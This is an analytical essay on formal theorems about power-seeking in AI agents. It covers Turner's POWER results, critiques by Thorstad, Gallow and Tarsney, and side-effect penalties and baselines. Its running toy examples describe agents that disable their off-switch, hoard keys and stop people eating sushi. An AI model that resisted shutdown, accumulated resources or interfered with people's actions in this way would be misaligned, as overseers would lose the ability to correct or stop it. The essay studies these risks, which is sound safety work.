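$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(a \text{ is optimal in } s)\ \geq_{\text{most}}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(a' \text{ is optimal in } s)$$

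$$\mathbb E\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_a,\gamma)\right]\ \geq_{\text{most}}\ \mathbb E\left[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s_{a'},\gamma)\right]$$

where $s_a$ is the state that follows action $a$. Each line has a further condition. For the line about optimality, the agent must have no way to the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ except by taking one of these actions, or an action with the same effects, in $s$. For the line about POWER, the agent must be unable to return to $s$ after taking $a'$.

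The off-switch world meets both conditions. START has only two moves, and the robot can't come back from OFF. If the robot waits, its only policy is to stay in OFF. Exchanging OFF with FREE turns that policy into "disable the switch, then stay in FREE", so the robot's options after disabling the switch include a copy of every option it has after waiting.

Turner and colleagues also apply the result to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase reduces the robot's options, so optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. The same theorem therefore predicts resistance to shutdown, which designers fear, along with the care they hope to get from option preservation.

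### Agents that care only about the long run

Exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments, because the two sets of options have to match step by step. The paper also proves a broader result for agents that maximise their average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1. How such an agent reaches its final pattern of behaviour doesn't affect its average reward.

The paper describes a final pattern by its *recurrent state distribution*, the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of patterns that the agent can reach. Suppose one set contains a copy of the other, and the patterns in these sets share no states with any outside pattern that is uniquely optimal for some reward function. Then ending up in the set that contains the copy is optimal for most reward functions, in the same sense of "most" as before.

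Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state $s_x$ in which the agent can stay forever:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(\text{ending up elsewhere is optimal})\ \geq_{\text{most}}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(\text{staying in } s_x \text{ is optimal})$$

The corollary requires only that the agent could stay forever in at least one other state. If there are two or more others, the vote is not always a tie.

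The corollary alone doesn't imply that the agent avoids *entering* $s_x$. A robot that tends not to stay forever on one particular spot in a room may still cross that spot. But if a robot can't leave the shutdown state, it must never enter that state if it is to end up elsewhere. The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man, allowing any reward function in place of the usual scoring. When a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run patterns available. Surviving is optimal for most reward functions, though hardly any of them resemble the real score.

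In the off-switch world, 30 of the 120 orders give OFF the highest reward of the four places where the robot could stay. Even in those 30, a robot with γ = 1 loses nothing by disabling the switch, spending a while in room A and going to OFF later. So the corollary implies that robots with γ = 1 tend not to end up in OFF, but it doesn't settle when those that do will accept shutdown.

These theorems apply only to agents that follow an optimal policy in a finite MDP whose current state they can fully observe. A small amount of randomness can also break the symmetry the theorems rely on. Suppose that, on every step the robot spends in FREE, A or B, there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault sends it to OFF. The robot then eventually ends up in OFF whatever it does, so its long-run average reward is always the reward for OFF. The corollary no longer applies, because there is no second state in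 which the robot could stay forever. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply either, because no policy that starts by disabling the switch is an exact mirror image of staying in OFF. Yet with γ = 0.9, the vote in the table is still 90 to 30, so the theorems' conditions are sufficient for the tendency but not necessary. Turner and colleagues list irregular randomness among the open problems, along with environments whose options are only "almost similar".

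More POWER also doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. In an example from the paper's appendix, with random rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action keeps a wider set of outcomes available, but it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. This can happen because POWER averages how well an agent could do across goals, whereas the probability of optimality measures how often an action is best.

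### Beyond optimal agents

Real systems are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a reward function, is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation of the settings turns every case in which it favours the first set into one in which it favours the second.

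In a simplified Pac-Man with three endings (the ghost, a cherry and an apple), an agent that values the endings at 10, 5 and 0, in some order, picks the ghost in two of the six orders and a fruit in the other four. If $n$ different permutations each redirect the procedure from the first set of outcomes to the second, and no two of them produce the same setting, then at least $n$ times as many settings favour the second set as the first. Here $n$ is 2, because the ghost's value can be swapped with that of either fruit. For a very patient robot in the off-switch world $n$ is 3, which accounts for the split of 90 to 30. The earlier theorems guaranteed only that at least as many settings would favour the second set as the first.

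Many kinds of procedure satisfy the definition of retargetability. One ignores its settings and picks an ending at random, so it gets a fruit two times out of three. Another reads a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. A procedure that goes to the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The prediction also depends on whether the settings assign rewards to actions or to final outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose four of them are fatal and only climbing down is safe. A procedure that gives each action a reward and picks the highest one will choose a fatal action for most settings, by four to one. A procedure that rewards final outcomes will usually climb down, because most outcomes require the player to be alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability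 over actions less worrying, but also less useful for getting a system to accomplish something.

For trained systems, the theorems link retargetability to competence. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room in Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards will make it leave. Suppose another algorithm can explore three more rooms, and each item the player holds at the end earns a different positive reward. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room, which contains a key, the reward for the key must be higher than the reward for a sword in another room. If the two rewards are swapped, the algorithm trains an agent that leaves to get the sword.

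"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" speculates that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently capable trained agents will therefore tend to seek power. The first half is plausible, since a training method that can produce only one behaviour is not much use. The second half depends on who chooses the settings, because designers can aim a retargetable system and could avoid settings they knew led to power-seeking. The paper excludes three kinds of system from its concerns: those whose goals match human interests, those that are not retargetable, and those that are retargetable only over their actions.

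### Which goals people and training produce

Every swap in these proofs has to yield a goal the agent could plausibly have. Turner and Tadepalli make this a condition of their theorem, and Turner has objected to the earlier results on the same ground. Designers reward features, such as points scored or glasses shelved, rather than choosing a separate number for each state. Shuffling such a goal usually produces one that follows no rule anyone would write down.

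Suppose a designer scores the household robot only on the electricity it uses and the noise it makes, with a weight on each. The robot uses no electricity and makes no noise in OFF, and it does both in every other state. OFF is therefore the best state whenever both weights are negative, and swapping the weights doesn't change that. Swapping the scores of OFF and another state could make the other state better only by scoring OFF as if the robot used electricity and made noise there.

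Realistic goals can also make the tendency stronger. Most useful goals reward something that only a working robot can produce. A robot rewarded for each glass it shelves has a reason to stay on, and this doesn't depend on the permutation argument. The goals people write may therefore favour staying on more strongly than the average goal in an orbit does.

Widening the set of goals can remove the tendency to seek power. Suppose a goal can assign any value to any complete history, including every button the agent pressed. Pressing buttons after shutdown has no effect on the world, but such a goal can still distinguish one sequence of presses from another. In a deterministic environment, there are then as many histories after shutdown as after survival, so as many goals favor shutdown as survival. The theorems therefore depend on the assumption that goals concern the states of the world, which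 is reasonable for most goals that people care about.

The largest gap is that the theorems count goals but do not model how training selects them. They give every member of an orbit equal weight, though Turner and colleagues concede that some members may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But training can favour some goals far more heavily than this suggests. For example, a neural network can learn four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible examples. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gets nearly all the others wrong, so if we simply counted functions, we would expect the network to fail. It generalises anyway because training does not pick at random from the functions that fit.

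Turner now accepts this criticism. He also rejects the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise their reward. In his view, reward is a signal that changes the network during training, and what the network ends up pursuing is a separate question. He thinks the theorems may still apply to goals that an agent represents internally and plans with, but he considers much of his effort on optimal policies misdirected.

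Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close part of the gap. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove under some simplifying assumptions that it is likely to avoid shutdown. This answers the complaint that the theorems ignore training, but not the complaint about addition, since the proof still needs assumptions about which of the compatible goals the agent learns. *The Veto Variable* makes the related point that the result is analytical, with no experiments to support it, and that it still relies on an idealisation, which now concerns training-compatible goals instead of optimal agents.

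### What does not follow from a vote

Thorstad gives the most detailed critique of the conclusions people draw from these theorems. One of his examples is an agent at the junction that values the terminal state at 3, two states on the left at 2 each, two on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with the 1 of a right-hand state gives an agent that goes right. But what the original agent would do with other values doesn't affect what it does with the values it has.

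The permutations could still matter if the agent might easily have had one of the permuted sets of values. Thorstad doubts this is true of an agent that learned its values reasonably well. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber's values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that he will commit a crime.

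This is a good reason not to read the vote as a probability, but it can still be read as a claim about how much depends on the choice of goal. In the off-switch world with γ = 0.9, three quarters of the orders favour disabling the switch, so if robots accept shutdown, it will be because designers chose a good goal or training produced one. Thorstad is fairly optimistic that training can do this, since language models already show a good grasp of morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right reasons. That is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does when it has a task to finish and the means to finish it.

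Thorstad also separates three easily confused claims: that power would help an agent achieve many of its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems are mainly about whether keeping options open serves an agent's goals, and those goals may be benign, such as saving the whales. His Dreamland example is also a problem for counting reward functions, because if Dreamland is large enough compared with the ordinary rooms, most reward functions make it optimal to enter and never leave.

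In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to argue that randomly selected desires favour choices that give the agent more choices later, leave less to chance, and preserve its current desires. But *The Veto Variable* points out that his analysis does not support a bias towards self-preservation. He would give no better than even odds that an agent with such desires makes choices that promote its own survival. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the shutdown result, and it suggests that the result depends on modelling shutdown as a single dead end among many alternatives.

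### Choices that power cannot rank

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the original idea in a more general setting. It replaces the MDP with a decision tree, and the sum of discounted rewards with any scale of preferences over final outcomes. An agent's power is the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Tarsney assumes that preferences are drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences, and almost never produces preferences that rate every outcome the same.

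On these assumptions, if one option allows every lottery that another allows, plus others, an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose it. This applies to survival if a surviving agent can get the same results as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Something close to this holds in the off-switch world, where a robot that disables the switch can still reach OFF one step later and has three other places to stay.

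Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no answer that holds for all random preferences. Tarsney's proof compares two options, shown here with five possible outcomes. With the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the other four with probability 1/4. With the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/7 and gets each of the others with probability 1/7.

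An easy-to-please agent, which values four outcomes at 1 and the fifth at 0, expects 1 from the first option, ruling out the bad outcome, and 6/7 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, expects 1/4 from the first option and 3/7 from the second. Ranking the two options by power therefore doesn't predict the choice unless we already know which kind of agent is choosing.

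Tarsney allows that the prediction becomes reliable again when near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be better placed than under almost any alternative, whatever it wants. Shutdown is a similarly clear case because it takes away nearly all of an agent's options at once. The difficulty matters more to a designer who has to decide which options an agent should preserve. An agent that guards against the worst outcomes will choose differently from one that keeps the best outcomes attainable, even though both preserve options.

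### Options as a means and options as a requirement

The theorems and the objections to them concern agents that value open options as a means to their goals, so it matters a great deal which goals are typical, which ones designers would write, and which ones training produces.

A recoverability property that requires options to stay open can change the vote. Suppose the robot must always be able to reach room A, with the same 120 reward functions and γ = 0.9. The 30 robots that would have waited can no longer do so, and the vote changes from 90–30 to 120–0. Requiring at least three of the five states to remain reachable has the same effect. Requiring OFF to remain reachable leaves the vote at 90–30.

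The objections to the theorems do little to weaken this conclusion. Because the rule applies to every goal, we don't need to know which goals are common. Tarsney's problem of ranking options doesn't arise either, because whoever writes the rule has already decided which options count. Thorstad's point that an agent acts on its actual values, not on permutations of them, now supports the conclusion, because the agent actually acts on the requirement to keep options open. The conclusion still assumes that the robot follows the rule, which is what a verifier is meant to guarantee.

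## The argument that keeping options leads to taking control

The argument that an option-preserving agent will take control has four steps:

1. The safety property counts the states that the agent can reach.
2. That count measures the agent's power.
3. The agent therefore acts to keep its power or to raise it.
4. To do so, it has to control its surroundings, including the people in them.

The step from the count to the agent's behaviour is sound in simple worlds, although readers may object to it because "preserve" sounds much more modest than "maximise". The claim about control is harder to defend, and it holds for only some options.

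### What the property counts

Unlike option preservation, many recoverability properties don't involve counting options. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), which applies control theory to guardrails for AI agents, defines the *safe set* as the largest set of states from which an agent can stay safe. To test whether a state is in the safe set, the method calculates how close to failure an agent starting there would ever come if it did its best to avoid failing. If this *safety value* is negative, the agent will eventually fail whatever it does.

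A state with one safe way forward passes this test just as a state with a thousand does, so the agent has no reason to collect options. In the off-switch world, suppose failure means a broken window. A robot that is off breaks nothing, so OFF is in the safe set and the robot may wait. Now suppose a pan is on a lit stove and failure means a kitchen fire. If the model contains nobody else who could turn off the stove, OFF is outside the safe set and the robot has to disable its switch. So a property that doesn't count options can still forbid shutdown, either because safety really depends on the robot or because the modeller left out somebody else who could turn off the stove.

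The rest of the argument concerns properties that protect many states at once and count a state as reachable if the agent can reach it through its own actions. The reward for future tasks that Krakovna and colleagues studied does both.

### The count as a measure of power

With one-state goals, POWER in a simple world is the fraction of states that the agent can reach, but which of two states has more POWER can depend on the choice of goals. The comparison at START avoids this problem because a robot that disables the switch can still settle anywhere it could have settled after waiting.

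*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* treats this kind of inclusion as the simplest sense of "more power". It also defines a stronger sense, in which the more powerful situation extends the agent's range of lotteries in every direction, so the agent can improve on whatever it would otherwise have chosen. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to providing this stronger kind of power.

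The two senses differ in how much risk an agent would accept. Suppose that trying to disable the switch carries a small chance of the outcome the robot likes least. If success extended the robot's range in every direction, any robot with preferences would accept a small enough risk. But a robot that wants to be off can get exactly what it wants by waiting, so it would accept no risk. Of the 120 reward functions counted earlier, with γ = 0.9, 90 favour disabling the switch and would justify some risk, while the other 30 would justify none.

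Having more options can be a disadvantage. Gallow points out that a longer menu takes longer to think about, and that having a longer menu than other people can cause resentment and competition. Giving up options can also strengthen an agent's position. If a seller would accept any price above $5,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $10,000, a buyer who visibly makes it impossible to pay more than $5,000 will probably get the car for that price. These cases depend on limited thinking time or on other people who respond, and the basic MDP contains neither. The count is therefore a fair measure of power over a passive environment, but it is less reliable when other people react to what the agent can do.

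### Why preserving and maximising coincide

*The Veto Variable* defines power-seeking as the tendency to move toward states that preserve optionality, so an agent that preserves its options seeks power by definition. This doesn't answer the objection that preserving options is different from maximising them, just as a museum guard has to keep the paintings safe but has no duty to acquire more.

The answer is that, in a deterministic world with a single agent, there are no more paintings to acquire. A move never brings new states within reach, because the agent could already have made that move. If Reach(*s*) is the set of states that the agent can get to from *s*, including *s* itself, then for any move from *s* to *s′*

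$$\text{Reach}(s')\subseteq\text{Reach}(s)$$

An agent can therefore have no more options tomorrow than it has today. Whenever some action loses no options, an agent told to maximise its options will choose among the same actions as an agent told to lose none.

Disabling the switch at START gives the robot no new options, but it prevents a loss of three states. An auditor who checked whether the robot had ever increased its options would find no increase, but would also find that the switch no longer worked.

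This is also why Turner and colleagues compare an action with its alternatives rather than with the agent's current power. An action that leaves the agent as powerful as before still counts as power-seeking in their sense if the alternative would have left it with less.

The set can't grow because it already includes everything the robot could reach by any means, including means that people would object to. While the robot is in START, a resident is about to switch it off, yet the model already counts FREE, A and B as its options because it could reach them by resisting. In the same way, the money in a bank counts as reachable by any agent able to rob the bank.

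If the designer counted only states that the robot could reach by permitted actions, and disabling the switch were not permitted, the robot in START would have one option, OFF. Waiting would then lose no options, and disabling the switch would gain three. The objector's distinction between keeping and acquiring options would matter again, but someone would have to specify which actions are permitted.

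Every choice a person makes shrinks the set of states they can reach. By this measure, oddly, nobody gains power over a lifetime, and a newborn baby is more powerful than the adult it becomes. Adults seem more powerful because they can do things sooner and more reliably, but a plain count of reachable states ignores speed and reliability.

### A reward, a penalty and a constraint

A designer can build option preservation into a robot as a reward for having options, a penalty for losing them, or a hard constraint against losing them. To compare these in the off-switch world, let *n* be the number of states among OFF, FREE, A and B that the robot can reach. *n* is 4 in every state except OFF, where it is 1.

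The reward adds β*n* on every step after the first. The penalty subtracts λ for each state that a move puts out of reach. The constraint forbids any move that lowers *n*. Suppose also that the resident wants the robot off, and that the robot's total task reward is *w* higher if it waits than if it disables the switch. With γ = 0.9, the weights on all steps after the first add up to 9, so the total reward for options is 36β if the robot disables the switch and 9β if it waits.

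| Form | Price of waiting | The robot disables the switch if |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of β per reachable state on every step | 27β | *w* is less than 27β |
| Penalty of λ per lost state | 3λ | *w* is less than 3λ |
| Constraint against losing states | the constraint forbids it | always |

The reward and the penalty are the same instruction in different units. If λ = βγ/(1 − γ), which is 9β here, then for any course of action in any deterministic world

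$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\lambda\,[n(s_t)-n(s_{t+1})]\;+\;\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^t\beta\, n(s_t)\;=\;\lambda\, n(s_0)$$

The first sum is the agent's total penalty, and the second is the total reward it would receive. They always add up to the same amount, which depends only on the starting state, so a plan with the most reward also has the least penalty. Replacing a reward for having options with the more modest penalty for losing them therefore doesn't change what the agent will do. A change penalty, which also penalizes gaining options, would give the same result here because no options are gained. The equivalence assumes that the penalty compares each state with the one just before it, and penalties with a different baseline can behave differently.

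With a reward or a penalty, the designer can set β or λ low enough that the robot follows a clear instruction to shut down. No task reward can outweigh the constraint, so the robot disables the switch however valuable waiting is. The constraint therefore rules out shutdown completely, even though it sounds the safest of the three forms and fits most naturally into a specification for a verifier.

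A constraint can also leave the robot with no permitted move. If the designer counts START as well, the robot can reach five states at first, and both of its moves make at least one of them unreachable. The constraint would forbid both moves, while under the reward or the penalty the robot would still choose the one with the smaller loss.

The three forms differ more if the designer uses discounted reachability. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total over the four states is 3.7 in FREE and 3.52 in A, because the other room is one step further away from A. A robot that is rewarded for options and has nothing else to do will leave A and stand in FREE. A loss-only penalty discourages the robot from leaving FREE but gives it no reason to return once it is in A. A constraint that sets a floor of 3.5 lets the robot stay in FREE, A or B indefinitely.

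### What favours the objector

The floor of 3.5 illustrates the objector's best point, which is that an agent can satisfy a constraint and then get on with its work. Once the robot is in FREE, the constraint gives it no reason to fetch, guard or stockpile anything, as long as its total stays above the floor.

The limit that Turner and colleagues proved for reversible steps, their Proposition 5.5, supports the same point. If all rewards lie between *b* and *c*, and one sure step leads from *s* to *s′* and another leads back, then

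$$\left|\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)-\text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\right|\le (c-b)(1-\gamma)$$

This is because an agent in *s* can step to *s′* and then do whatever it would have done if it had started there. It collects the reward of *s′* first, and every other reward arrives one step late. The loss from this delay is 1 − γ times the gap between the average reward the agent would have collected from *s′* and the reward of *s′* itself. That gap is at most *c* − *b*. Swapping the two states in this argument gives the other half of the result.

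If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, a reversible step changes POWER by at most 0.01. Walking to a key ten such steps away therefore raises a robot's POWER by at most 0.1, or 0.01 if γ is 0.999. A designer who tolerated small changes in POWER could ignore much ordinary fetching and carrying.

The proof shows slightly more than the proposition. Its bound on how much POWER the agent can *gain* by moving from *s* to *s′* uses only the step in that direction, so no single deterministic step can raise POWER by more than (*c* − *b*)(1 − γ), even if the agent can't return. Losses have no such limit unless the agent can return. In the off-switch world with γ = 0.9 and one-state goals, disabling the switch raises POWER by 0.04, and waiting lowers it by 0.56.

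In the deterministic model, a patient agent gains almost no POWER by accumulating things such as keys, but it can lose a great deal by being off. The model therefore predicts resistance to shutdown much more clearly than it predicts accumulation.

### Why an agent would hold spare options

The prediction changes when an agent can lose options by chance. In the deterministic house, a spare key stays in its drawer until the robot needs it. In a real house, people lose keys, batteries wear out and somebody uses the last egg. An agent that does nothing will then lose options on average, so it has to act to preserve them.

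Economists studied part of this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which deals with environmental decisions whose consequences are uncertain and irreversible. Suppose that developing a valley is worth 10, and that preserving it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with even odds. If the owner has to decide now, developing is better, because preserving is worth 8 on average. But if the owner can wait to find out what preserving is worth, they will develop in the first case and preserve in the second, for an average of 13. The extra 3 is the *quasi-option value* of leaving the valley alone for now. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) compares this measure with a similar one that economists use when a firm is considering whether to postpone an investment it could not recover.

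*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's book on cost–benefit analysis, adds that the delay gains nothing if no new information can arrive. Options that nobody could ever turn out to want have no quasi-option value, so this reasoning doesn't support keeping every state reachable. It also doesn't support acquisition, since it gives the owner a reason to keep this valley but not to buy the next one.

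Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, comes closer to giving a reason for holding extra options. He studied people who pick a menu now and one item from it later. A person with a *preference for flexibility* regards a menu as at least as good as any part of it, and may regard two menus combined as better than either alone. A traveller who packs both a swimsuit and a novel has this preference. Kreps proved that, given a further consistency condition, such people choose as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. They value a menu by adding up the value of its best item under each possible taste.

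POWER has the same form, with goals in place of tastes and courses of action in place of items on a menu. An agent that protects its POWER therefore behaves like somebody who doesn't know what they will want. Kreps later reinterpreted the theorem as a model of *unforeseen contingencies*, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini then extended it in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*. If an agent is guarding against events it can't list in advance, there is no obvious point at which it has enough options.

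A threshold does provide a stopping point, but it can be surprisingly far away. Suppose a specification requires that the robot still be able to open a cupboard at the end of some period, with probability at least 0.99. Each key has a 1 per cent chance per day of getting lost for good, independently of the others, and the robot can't replace lost keys during the period. The number of keys it needs at the start depends on the length of the period:

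| Period | Keys needed |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 |
| 100 days | 11 |
| 365 days | 179 |

The specification covers a single cupboard and doesn't require the robot to accumulate anything. If the robot could replace keys as it lost them, it would need far fewer. But it would then depend on a locksmith and on a resident who lets it out of the house, so it would have a reason to protect its access to both.

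Collecting the spares doesn't raise the robot's power above its starting level either. On the first day, its best chance of opening the cupboard at the end of the year already depends on collecting them, so its chance will be lower if it stays where it is. Preserving power and maximising it still coincide, but the robot now has to act to preserve its power, and some of those actions look like hoarding.

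The logical form of recoverability is even stricter, because it requires a way back from every state that could arise. No number of spare keys is enough, since the robot might lose them all. It has to make losing them all impossible, perhaps by locking one key away where nobody in the house can reach it.

An agent that merely leans towards having options behaves differently. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe choice, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. An agent with randomly chosen desires that sticks to its initial plan is much more likely to play than to take the safe choice, because most of the possible plans begin with playing. It is biased towards having more choices but not towards guaranteeing them. The argument for spare keys therefore applies to an agent whose specification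 sets a probability threshold. A threshold of 0.99 would rule out Russian roulette, since an agent survives a round five times in six.

### Which options compete with other people's

Whether holding 179 keys harms anyone depends on whose keys they are. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They describe this as an extrapolation from their theorems and say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

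To fill the gap, Thorstad considers the possibility that an agent might take as many resources as possible, both to widen its own options and to stop people from using those resources to restrict them. Following Gallow, he replies that disempowering people might itself reduce the agent's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. He also argues that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

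Thorstad's point about how much an agent values its options is a good reply when the safety property is a reward or a penalty, because a large enough *w* makes the robot wait. It fails when the property is a hard constraint, which can't be traded off against anything else. The point about losing people to interact with depends on the model. The off-switch world contains no people, so the robot loses nothing by disregarding them. Their loss would count only if a designer put people into the model and counted what the robot can do with their help.

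An agent can gain some options without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney observes that free information never shrinks the range of results an agent can bring about, because the agent can always ignore what it has learned. A robot that memorises the floor plan has more usable options, and the residents have as many as before. Some knowledge, such as the combination to a resident's safe, is an exception, but most knowledge of this kind is harmless. The internal states in Thorstad's Dreamland are also harmless.

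Whether a robot that keeps its options open deprives others of physical things depends on supply. If a locksmith will cut any number of keys cheaply, the robot's collection is only a nuisance. If the house has three keys and nobody can make more, a robot that takes all three has about a 75 per cent chance of opening the cupboard after 100 days. The residents then have no keys, and the robot still doesn't satisfy the specification. If it does its best whenever it can't reach a threshold, it behaves just like a robot told to maximise that chance, and would take a fourth key if it found one.

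In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) expects this kind of competition from agents with badly specified goals, since "There are only so many resources to go around." He also imagines thousands of narrow systems competing for people's limited attention. Gallow, however, sees no reason to think that an agent's power and humanity's are zero-sum if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends. An agent that wants digits of π and a resident who wants dinner may hardly get in each other's way.

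But Gallow's point helps least with an agent that has to keep a very wide range of goals attainable. Unlike an agent with one narrow goal, it needs whatever serves any of those goals, which includes most of what people use for their own purposes. It therefore has a reason to hold on to scarce things, such as the last egg or the only socket.

The conflict over the off-switch doesn't come from scarcity. If the robot's specification guarantees that it can reach room A, the resident can no longer stop it at any time, even though the robot may be polite and may never need anything in room A. Plenty of keys, sockets and eggs would remove every other conflict in this section, but not this one.

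## Preventing other people's irreversible actions

A resident who switches the robot off removes nearly all of its options at once. Residents also remove options in small, ordinary ways, such as eating the last egg, posting a letter or throwing out a newspaper. If a safety property requires the robot to keep many states reachable, and doesn't distinguish between losses the robot causes and those other people cause, the robot has a reason to prevent all of these actions. Researchers who work on side effects call such prevention *interference*.

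Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld called Sushi to isolate the problem. In a restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action the agent takes. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry person eats it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which has nothing to do with the food, but on the way it can step into the dish's square and knock the dish off the belt.

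Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish is uneaten. Taking the dish off the belt keeps those states reachable. By this measure, eating the sushi is irreversible, like breaking a vase, so the agent has a reason to stop the person from eating it, even though it was made for them. Similarly, a software agent that had to keep every version of a file restorable would have a reason to stop a colleague from permanently deleting one, even if the colleague was entitled to do so.

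### When it pays to interfere

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues turn this into a definition. They start with a *default policy*, a course of action such as doing nothing. An agent should depart from it only to complete its current task, and interference is a departure for any other purpose. To detect a reason for such departures, they remove the task reward, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward for keeping future tasks possible. The value of a policy π is then

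$$W_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right]$$

An *interference incentive* exists if some policy has a higher $W$ from the initial state than the default policy. Even an agent with no task would then gain by departing from the default.

Their smallest example has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The agent starts in $x_0$. Action *a* leads to $x_1$, which is permanent, and action *b* keeps the agent in $x_0$. The default policy always chooses *a*. In the restaurant case, $x_0$ could stand for "the dish is uneaten" and $x_1$ for "the person has eaten it". Action *a* would then be leaving the dish alone, and *b* would be holding on to it.

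There are two possible future tasks, "be in $x_0$" with probability $F(0)$ and "be in $x_1$" with probability $F(1)$. An agent in $x_0$ has already achieved the first and can achieve the second one step later, so their values are 1 and γ. An agent in $x_1$ has achieved the second and can never achieve the first, so the values are 1 and 0. Leaving out the weight β, the auxiliary rewards for all steps after the first add up to

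- γ*F*(1) if the agent follows the default;
- γ(*F*(0) + γ*F*(1)) if it stays in $x_0$.

Interference therefore pays whenever

$$F(0)>(1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

With γ = 0.9, this holds if the task that needs the uneaten dish has a probability above 1 in 11. With γ = 0.99, 1 in 100 is enough. A patient agent interferes at such low probabilities because it loses almost nothing by holding the dish. If somebody turns out to want the dish eaten, the agent can let go of it one step late, but it can never get an eaten dish back. The usual reason for preserving options therefore leads the agent to interfere with something that belongs to somebody else.

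A requirement to keep the starting state reachable has the same problem. It sets $F(0)$ to 1 and $F(1)$ to 0, so for every γ above 0 the agent does better by interfering.

### Three states to compare with

The obvious repair is to hold the agent responsible only for losses it causes. That requires a baseline, a state with which to compare the current one. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward as its task reward minus a penalty, β times the deviation of the current state $s_t$ from the baseline $s'_t$. One of their measures of deviation is *relative reachability*, the average loss of reachability over all states:

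$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

This is a loss-only penalty, because a state that is easier to reach than from the baseline contributes zero. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner and colleagues proposed in *Conservative Agency*, instead compares how well the agent could do on a set of goals. It is a change penalty, so it also counts gains. Either measure works with any baseline, but each of the three common baselines creates a different problem.

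The *starting-state baseline* is the state in which the agent began. It works when the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise the agent is held responsible for everything that happens, including the movement of a clock's hands. This is the baseline that gives the agent a reason to take the sushi.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. In the restaurant, the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for its loss. But this baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own good work, which researchers call *offsetting*. Suppose a vase is on the belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent can avoid further penalty by collecting its reward and then putting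 the vase back on the belt to break.

The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid.

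Comparing only one step at a time misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing further. Implementations therefore use *inaction rollouts*, which simulate doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline state and compare the two futures. The penalty for breaking the vase then applies when the agent lets go.

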